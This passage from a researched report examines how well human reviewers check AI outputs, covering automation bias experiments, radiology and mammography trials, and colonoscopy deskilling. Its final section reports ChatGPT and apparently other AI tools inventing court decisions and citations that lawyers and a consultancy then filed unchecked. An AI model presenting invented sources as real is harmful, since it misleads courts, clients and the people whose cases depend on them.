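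This is clear augmentation, though some of the gain may come from having a second look at the case. Synergy looks unlikely, because even the lowest-scoring of seven Gemini models followed the reference work 71.6% of the time without a doctor on a larger set of 3,200 similar cases. The comparison is rough because the cases differed, and the grading may have favoured the AI. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that the grading penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, so a model that lists every possible test can score higher than a doctor who sensibly leaves some out.

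Pooling the medical studies doesn't yet settle whether clinicians and AI do better together than either does alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician didn't always improve the results. The estimate of AI's effect on clinicians' diagnostic accuracy came from just two studies, and its confidence interval ran from less than a tenth of unaided accuracy to more than 30 times as much, which is too wide to show whether AI helped or harmed.

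### How far the results apply to real reviewers

None of the individual experiments described here tested the strongest models available in late 2026. If relative skill decides the outcome, people should lower accuracy more often as models improve. But this isn't inevitable. In the conversations with GPT-4o, people working with the model did better than the model alone, even though it was well ahead of them.

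Participants often differ from the people an organisation would choose as reviewers. Many were students or crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one would be a poor choice to check an AI that can. In the 2024 analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference, but in the 2026 update crowdworkers gained less from AI than others did. Most experiments also gave people nothing like the letter office's briefing packs, where a clerk can look up a doubtful claim. For both reasons, the experiments may underestimate what a qualified reviewer with good sources can do.

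The error rates in the experiments may bias the results the other way. An AI that is wrong on 27 of 100 cases gives people plenty of errors to correct. At work, errors may be much rarer, and the low-prevalence effect could then reduce the share that people catch.

Some experiments also used very few cases, including one in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis that estimated accuracy from only 15 images. Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this problem, because accuracy might differ on another 15 images. When Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the choice of questions in the older dataset, the advantage of people with AI remained for judging the sentiment of texts but not for logical reasoning.

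Many of the experiments in the 2024 analysis measured only overall accuracy, so they can't show whether people prevent rare but very serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that preventing such errors might justify including people in radiology or bail decisions.

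## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs and reject right ones

The comparisons of people and AI show that reviewers often make an AI's results worse, but overall scores don't show where the review went wrong. In a single review, the reviewer looks at the case, forms a view, reads the AI's answer, weighs it against that view, and then approves or changes the output. Problems along the way can cause over-reliance (accepting an output the reviewer should have rejected) or under-reliance (rejecting or discounting an output the reviewer should have accepted).

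### Looking at the case and forming a view

Some reviewers miss errors because they don't know what a right answer looks like. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

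Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of typing errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures that belonged to a different year or category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, even though a summary of the rules appeared on every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. These percentages are rough, since each comes from one or a few tables, but they suggest that the same gap in knowledge can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output and reject a right one.

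### Reading the AI's answer

People who can judge a case well on their own may still follow a bad suggestion. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with suggestions from a simulated AI that favoured some racial groups. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without suggestions but followed a severely biased AI's picks about 90% of the time. This comparison shows that most of the bias in their choices came from the AI's suggestions.

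People trained to be critical of AI can still accept its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports on a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

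Three other physicians, who didn't know which group was which, graded the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

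These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If the planted errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the adjusted drop on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger. But the physicians weren't simply copying, since they still put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62% of the cases with planted errors, again assuming the errors didn't affect other cases.

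Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. It is also weak evidence of how often physicians would catch errors at work, where wrong recommendations are probably much rarer than one in two and the low-prevalence effect could make them harder to notice. A follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge meant to reduce automation bias.

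### Whether people trust a wrong AI more than a wrong colleague

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information ordinarily has this effect, whether or not it comes from an automated system. A physician who gets bad advice from a colleague or reads an error in a textbook will presumably do worse too.

The trial can't settle this. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups received recommendations from GPT-4o, with no comparison group that had a human adviser or worked without AI. The trial therefore compared good advice with bad advice, and good advice would be expected to improve diagnoses whoever gave it.

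To decide the matter, researchers would need a control group that received the same recommendations, word for word, in the belief that they came from an experienced physician. The part of the effect that is special to automation would then be:

(score with right advice − score with wrong advice, both labelled AI) − (score with right advice − score with wrong advice, both labelled human)

If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, this should be about zero. Adding a group that gets no advice would test whether physicians with a flawed AI do worse than physicians with no AI, which is a separate question.

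In an earlier experiment with a similar design, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis, and two of the diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had prepared them all, but half of the participants believed they came from an AI and the other half believed they came from an experienced radiologist.

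Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they followed it just as much. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy especially when the problem was somewhere X-ray readers are known to overlook, such as behind the heart.

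This supports the reply, but not conclusively, because the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the labels. In a later study with the same materials but only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI, so the label can sometimes matter. Changing only the label also doesn't test whether the way an AI writes is persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, considers it plausible that the fluent, confident language of generative models makes people more likely to accept their errors, but found no study that tested this directly.

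The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests expertise offers some protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
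|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. An organisation that judges its reviewers on ordinary days, when the AI is mostly right, might therefore not notice which of them can catch the AI's errors.

Whether the reviewer would have believed a colleague just as readily may not matter much to someone who relies on a human check, since the error gets through either way. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If people are especially inclined to believe machines, teaching them about the failings of AI should help. If they anchor on whatever answer they see first, it may be more useful to have them form their own view beforehand. Gaube and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice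 after an initial look at the case, whereas a computer may give its advice before that first look.

Following wrong advice isn't always a mistake in reasoning. A physician who has good reason to think that an AI is right nine times in ten will sometimes defer to it when it is wrong, and may still be more accurate overall. To show that people weigh advice badly, researchers have to compare people's decisions with the best decisions possible given the information those people had.

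### Weighing two readings of the same X-ray

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 227 professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. They read some X-rays alone, some with the AI's predicted probabilities, some with the patient's history (such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results), and some with both. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, abnormal opacity in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it. Most of the conditions the radiologists assessed have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

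The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal reader who combined its predictions with a radiologist's own assessment would have beaten 86% of them. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. In a survey afterwards, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate.

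The average effect was about zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction fell in the uncertain middle range. The losses are odd, since extra information should never make an ideal reasoner worse off on average, because they could simply ignore it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two errors. **Automation neglect** means giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own. **Signal dependence neglect** means treating the AI's reading and one's own as independent evidence when they overlap, as they do here because both come from the same X-ray. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring describes the second error as a failure to account for duplicate information.

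An invented example shows how the errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that this patient has it, while the AI estimates 30% from the same image. If the AI detected everything the radiologist saw and some further detail, the best estimate is the AI's 30%, because the radiologist's reading adds no information.

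A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source will instead raise their estimate, because the AI's 30% is well above the usual 10% and looks like a second warning. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9, from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 7. If the radiologist applies the same multiplier to their own odds of 1 to 1, they get 3.9 to 1, or 79%, which counts the shadow twice.

| How the radiologist uses the AI's 30% | Final estimate |
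|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% |
| Combines the two readings correctly | 30% |
| Allows for the overlap but gives the AI a quarter of the proper weight | 45% |
| Treats it as independent and gives it full weight | 79% |
| Treats it as independent and gives it a quarter of full weight | 58% |

Automation neglect alone moves the radiologist in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI still helps a little. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds generally for someone who weighs their own evidence correctly. Signal dependence neglect can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. When the radiologist makes both errors, the low weight on the AI limits the damage, but they still end up further from the right answer than without the AI.

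To find out which errors real radiologists make, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model:

log odds with the AI = (weight on AI × AI's evidence) + (weight on self × log odds without the AI)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the multiplier in the example. An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own view, and adjusts the AI's evidence for whatever they already know from the image. The version that fitted best had no such adjustment and gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to the radiologist's own view. It was also the only version tested that reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

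In about a quarter of readings, the theory implied that the AI should help even a radiologist who double-counts. The radiologists' estimates in those readings moved an average of 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. In the other three-quarters, they moved three or four points further away. These changes nearly cancel out, so the average distance from the verdict barely changed.

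Reasons for under-reliance may differ between professions. Moehring told Krass that in another experiment, professional fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true, and that when the AI was very confident, they did worse than it did alone. The fact-checkers were mainly overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right but gave the AI's too little weight. Showing fact-checkers how often they are wrong might therefore help more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

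It is less clear how far the radiology results extend to chatbots. Chatbots don't usually give a probability, so researchers lack an obvious standard for how much a person should have changed their mind. But people can under-use chatbots too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access may have fallen short of the model partly because of what they asked it, rather than how they weighed its replies.

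### What the radiologists knew that the AI didn't

Giving radiologists the patient's history improved their accuracy, bringing their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict. The AI had only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The improvement is small, but it supports the common argument that people should stay involved because they have information about a case that the AI lacks.

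Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI, given how the radiologists actually behaved. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared leaving the case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. Assigning cases by a rule of this kind is called routing. They weighed the harm from wrong decisions against a cost of about $10 for each radiologist's reading, and their detailed results are for lung opacity.

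If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, but even when the cost is very large, radiologists should handle only 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Having radiologists work with the AI is rarely the best choice. Its prediction helps them when it is confident that nothing is wrong, but the AI alone is more accurate in those cases, and when the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better without seeing its prediction. They also took about 4% longer when they saw it.

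If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be assigned to a radiologist working with the AI. Practice or better tools might therefore change the result, since the participants had seen 50 worked examples of the AI's output but hadn't used it for months with feedback. The AI was an academic system first published in 2019. A stronger one might handle more cases alone, or might help radiologists with more of them.

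The calculation also doesn't show how radiologists would behave under such a rule. Once they knew that the AI had kept the easy cases, they might expect every remaining patient to be ill. And because the AI's own predictions determine which cases radiologists see, no radiologist would see the cases in which it is confidently wrong. The calculation counts those errors but gives them the same weight as any other missed diagnosis, so a hospital especially worried about a few catastrophic misses might still want a person to review those cases.

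The result supports using radiologists for about half the cases when misses are very harmful, which contradicts the idea that a more accurate AI makes them unnecessary. But it is also evidence against the usual form of human oversight, in which a person sees the AI's answer to every case and then decides.

### Acting on a doubt

Approving an output is usually less work than acting on a suspected error. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by having half of their participants type in the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. The other half only had to mark it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more errors.

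But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall they judged 68% of the tables correctly, compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object without changing how well they could tell right figures from wrong ones. An organisation that worries mainly about missed errors should still be concerned, because a clerk who doubts a paragraph may have to search the briefing packs and rewrite it, which is much more work than typing a number.

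Paying for accuracy had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small, at £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants, or an average of 7.5 pence each on top of the £1.95 they earned for the task. But Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and this made no significant difference either. Perhaps the participants in both studies were already trying. A bonus can't help someone who doesn't know the reporting rules, or who double-counts evidence without realising it.

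Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants, a little under half, about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall than people with a favourable view of AI. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to participants' later answers.

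This result isn't enough reason for organisations to recruit sceptics as reviewers. Beck and colleagues didn't assign people their attitudes, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts may explain why sceptics checked better. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures. This did little harm in the experiment, where objecting was usually the correct response, but the same tendency to object could do more harm than good with an AI that is rarely wrong.

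## AI with human readers in hospitals

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists read images of past patients, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. Studies in hospitals that use AI on current patients are more realistic, because doctors have their ordinary workloads, disease is rare, and researchers can sometimes follow patients for years to learn who was ill. But they rarely include a group in which the AI works alone, so they seldom show how much the doctors add.

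### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second radiologist unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

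The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but overlooked, while others were invisible at the time or grew quickly afterwards. Counting them is one of the few ways to detect errors that every reader missed.

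Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading. The totals were 82 and 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of standard reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening narrowly passed because 1.18 is below 1.2. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance.

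| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The radiologists also did 44% less reading, or roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

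Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Standard screening might have found some of the other extra cancers in a later round. Some might never have caused harm, so finding them would be overdiagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

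The trial compared AI plus one or two radiologists with two radiologists without AI. No group used AI alone or a single radiologist without AI, so the results support the combined system but can't show how much of its accuracy came from the radiologists. Gommers told The ASCO Post, in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, that the study doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. The trial isn't evidence against replacing them either, because it didn't test AI alone. It does show that a screening programme that adds AI can drop the second human reading on most scans without a large increase in interval cancers.

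The benefit may depend on what the AI replaces. In the United States, Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins studied the use of AI when only one radiologist reads each mammogram. The AI made no significant difference to how many cancers the radiologists found or how many women they called back for more tests, according to AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*.

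### Scans that no radiologist reads

Elías-Cabot and colleagues went further than MASAI in a Spanish study of 31,301 women, which Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. When the AI rated a mammogram as low risk, the programme treated it as normal and no radiologist read it. Two radiologists read each of the other mammograms with AI support. Compared with standard double reading, this cut the radiologists' work by 63.6%. It raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back from 4.8% to 5.5%. The programme called back about seven more women for each extra cancer it found, roughly the same ratio of callbacks to cancers as before.

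The low-prevalence effect may explain part of this result. If nearly all the cancers were among the scans that radiologists still read, cancer was almost three times as common in those scans as in the full set. People who expect to find more tend to miss less and raise more false alarms, which fits the rise in both detection and callbacks. But the AI's markings could have had the same effect, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

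A detection rate also leaves out any cancers that both methods missed. To learn how safe it is to clear women without a radiologist, researchers need to follow them for interval cancers, as MASAI did.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) gives more direct evidence on AI alone. It tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in the UK's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%. Both sensitivities are well below those in MASAI, probably in part because longer follow-up counts more cancers that were not visible on the original scan.

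The AI was better than a single reader at finding cancer, but it raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. This doesn't show that it would do better than two readers who settle their disagreements. RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography* describes a simulation on more than 249,000 Danish mammograms in which AI replaced only one of the two radiologists. Replacing the first reader didn't reduce cancer detection, but replacing the second lowered sensitivity slightly.

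Google's system also ran on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the system needed a new threshold for flagging scans. A hospital that relied on AI alone to read mammograms would still need people to notice such a change.

Results from one programme may not carry over to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, measured accuracy as the chance that an AI gives a higher score to a scan with cancer than to one without. The average across studies was about 89%, but a new study could plausibly find anything from 73% to 96%. The review concludes that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to support replacing radiologists with autonomous AI.

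Researchers have tested AI eye screening with no specialist checking the results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which an AI examined 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without damage. Both figures met the targets that the trial had set in advance for the FDA, the US medical regulator. The result counts against the claim that a person must approve every medical AI output. But the task was narrow, and the trial measured accuracy rather than what happened to the patients whom the AI wrongly cleared.

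### Radiologists who came to reject fewer flags

Most hospital AI still leaves the decision to a doctor, whose response to it can change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a hospital system that introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022 to find pulmonary embolisms, blood clots that block arteries in the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, from before and after the AI was introduced. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue, shows an orange alert and highlights the suspicious area. A radiologist then makes the diagnosis.

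Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. In the first year they rejected about 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off.

One explanation is that radiologists saw what happened to their patients and concluded that the AI's flags were usually right. Another is that they increasingly over-relied on the AI, accepting its flags without examining them closely. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Turnover may also have contributed, since the average radiologist was active in the data for only 1.7 years.

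Agreement rates can't show which explanation is right, because they don't show which patients had a clot. Suppose 88 of every 100 flags are correct. Radiologists who rejected 30 of every 100 in the first year must have dismissed at least 18 real clots, while those who rejected 12 in the second year may have made no mistakes. If only 70 of every 100 flags are correct, radiologists may have made no mistakes in the first year but must have accepted at least 18 false alarms in the second. The same agreement rates could therefore mean that radiologists improved or that they got worse.

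Of 35,896 patients whose first scan involved the AI, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. The table shows what happened after the radiologist and the AI had disagreed about the first scan, though follow-up scans may not settle who was right.

| Result of the second scan | Only the AI had seen a clot | Only the radiologist had seen a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Both saw no clot | 65.4% | 54.2% |
| Both saw a clot | 30.8% | 14.6% |
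| Only the radiologist saw a clot | 3.8% | 31.2% |
| Only the AI saw a clot | 0% | 0% |

About two-thirds of the repeat scans showed no clot, which is weak evidence that radiologists were usually right to reject a flag. The percentages imply only about 26 patients in the first column and 48 in the second. These patients are also unlikely to be typical, because doctors presumably order a second scan when something worries them. Clots can also form or dissolve between scans, so a clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot the first time, they both saw one again in only 36% of repeat scans.

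Other outcomes changed little. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, and patients' death rates stayed about the same. This makes a large benefit or harm less likely, although gains for some patients could have offset losses for others.

An agreement rate also doesn't measure how carefully someone checked the AI's output. The system recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected the fewest alerts (about 8%) and those who inspected the most (about 45%) both accepted around 81% of the AI's flags. A group in between, who inspected about 26%, accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who inspected the fewest alerts bypassed the AI and relied on their own judgement, while those who inspected the most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject some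 of its flags.

### Whether doctors lose skill

If working with AI makes doctors worse at spotting disease on their own, their checks could become less effective the longer a hospital uses the AI. They would probably catch fewer of the diseases the AI misses, and they would be poorer substitutes when it breaks down. The hospital might not notice the decline, because the doctors and the AI together could keep performing well until the AI fails.

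The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then performed colonoscopies both with and without it. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

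The comparison covers only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the tool was introduced and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If a reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 60% to about 47%.

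The drop may not be a loss of skill, however. The study was observational, the patients before and after differed, and Zhou notes that the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may not have been chosen at random. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, and these matter most for preventing cancer.

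A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
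|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the drop in Poland.

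The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Such a loss would still matter to a hospital that uses AI every day and expects its doctors to catch what the AI misses. Neither study directly measured that ability, which would require testing whether doctors catch fewer of the AI's errors after months of working with it.

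*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined three years of continued AI use at one Japanese centre, where half the examination rooms had it. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, while the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may get better or worse over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

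*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors with AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths, in which case they could miss more of the growths that matter most without having lost any skill. Differences between the patients could also explain the result, since the study didn't randomise them and an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp.

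## Human checks in court filings, consultancy reports and government decisions

The doctors in the hospital studies looked at most of the scans, but some well-known failures in law and consulting happened because nobody had properly checked the documents, even though the names on them implied that someone had.

### Invented cases in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it invented court decisions that he cited. Schwartz couldn't practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true.

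That made LoDuca responsible for checking it. Judge Castel (2023) recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that LoDuca read it for style and looked up none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up decisions by citation. He searched for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. Castel wasn't sure whether Schwartz did this before the first filing or before a later one that vouched for the case, but Schwartz kept silent either way. Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could have made the case up.

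Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel eventually ordered LoDuca to produce nine of them. Looking up nine citations would probably have taken less than half an hour. Reading the supposed text of *Varghese* would also have raised doubts, since it begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a passenger's complaint about being denied a seat. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

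In Mata's case, the judge discovered that the decisions were invented before he could rely on them, but a Georgia trial court relied on two non-existent cases in an order refusing to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce. She had argued that her husband hadn't made a proper effort to find her before the divorce went through. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) observed for the state's Court of Appeals that the husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and appeared to have drafted the order. Reason (2025) explains that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders.

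The lawyer should have checked those citations before filing them, and the judge before signing the order. Looking up the two cases would have taken a few minutes. Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal, and the husband's lawyer replied with a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeal court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could. It made no finding on how the fake cases had got into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief. Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that a year later the same court dealt with another trial order, also drafted by a party's lawyer, that contained a hallucinated error.

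In both Mata's case and Shahid's, the opposing side pointed out the problem. Opponents have good reason to doubt each other's citations, but LoDuca was relying on a colleague he had good reason to trust. A quick lookup shows whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to tell whether it supports the argument, which might take 10 or 20 minutes per citation.

### Consultancy reports

No opposing lawyer checks a consultancy report. In late 2025 the Canadian arm of EY, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty programmes. It credited two partners and a senior manager. Almost all the web addresses in its list of sources were broken or fake, according to *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting such problems. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity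 Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* reports that 16 of the 27 citations were hallucinated.

EY's report cited a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. The same false citation had appeared six months earlier in a post on a financial technology website, so it may have come from there. EY also valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion on one page and gave the same figure for unused points alone on another.

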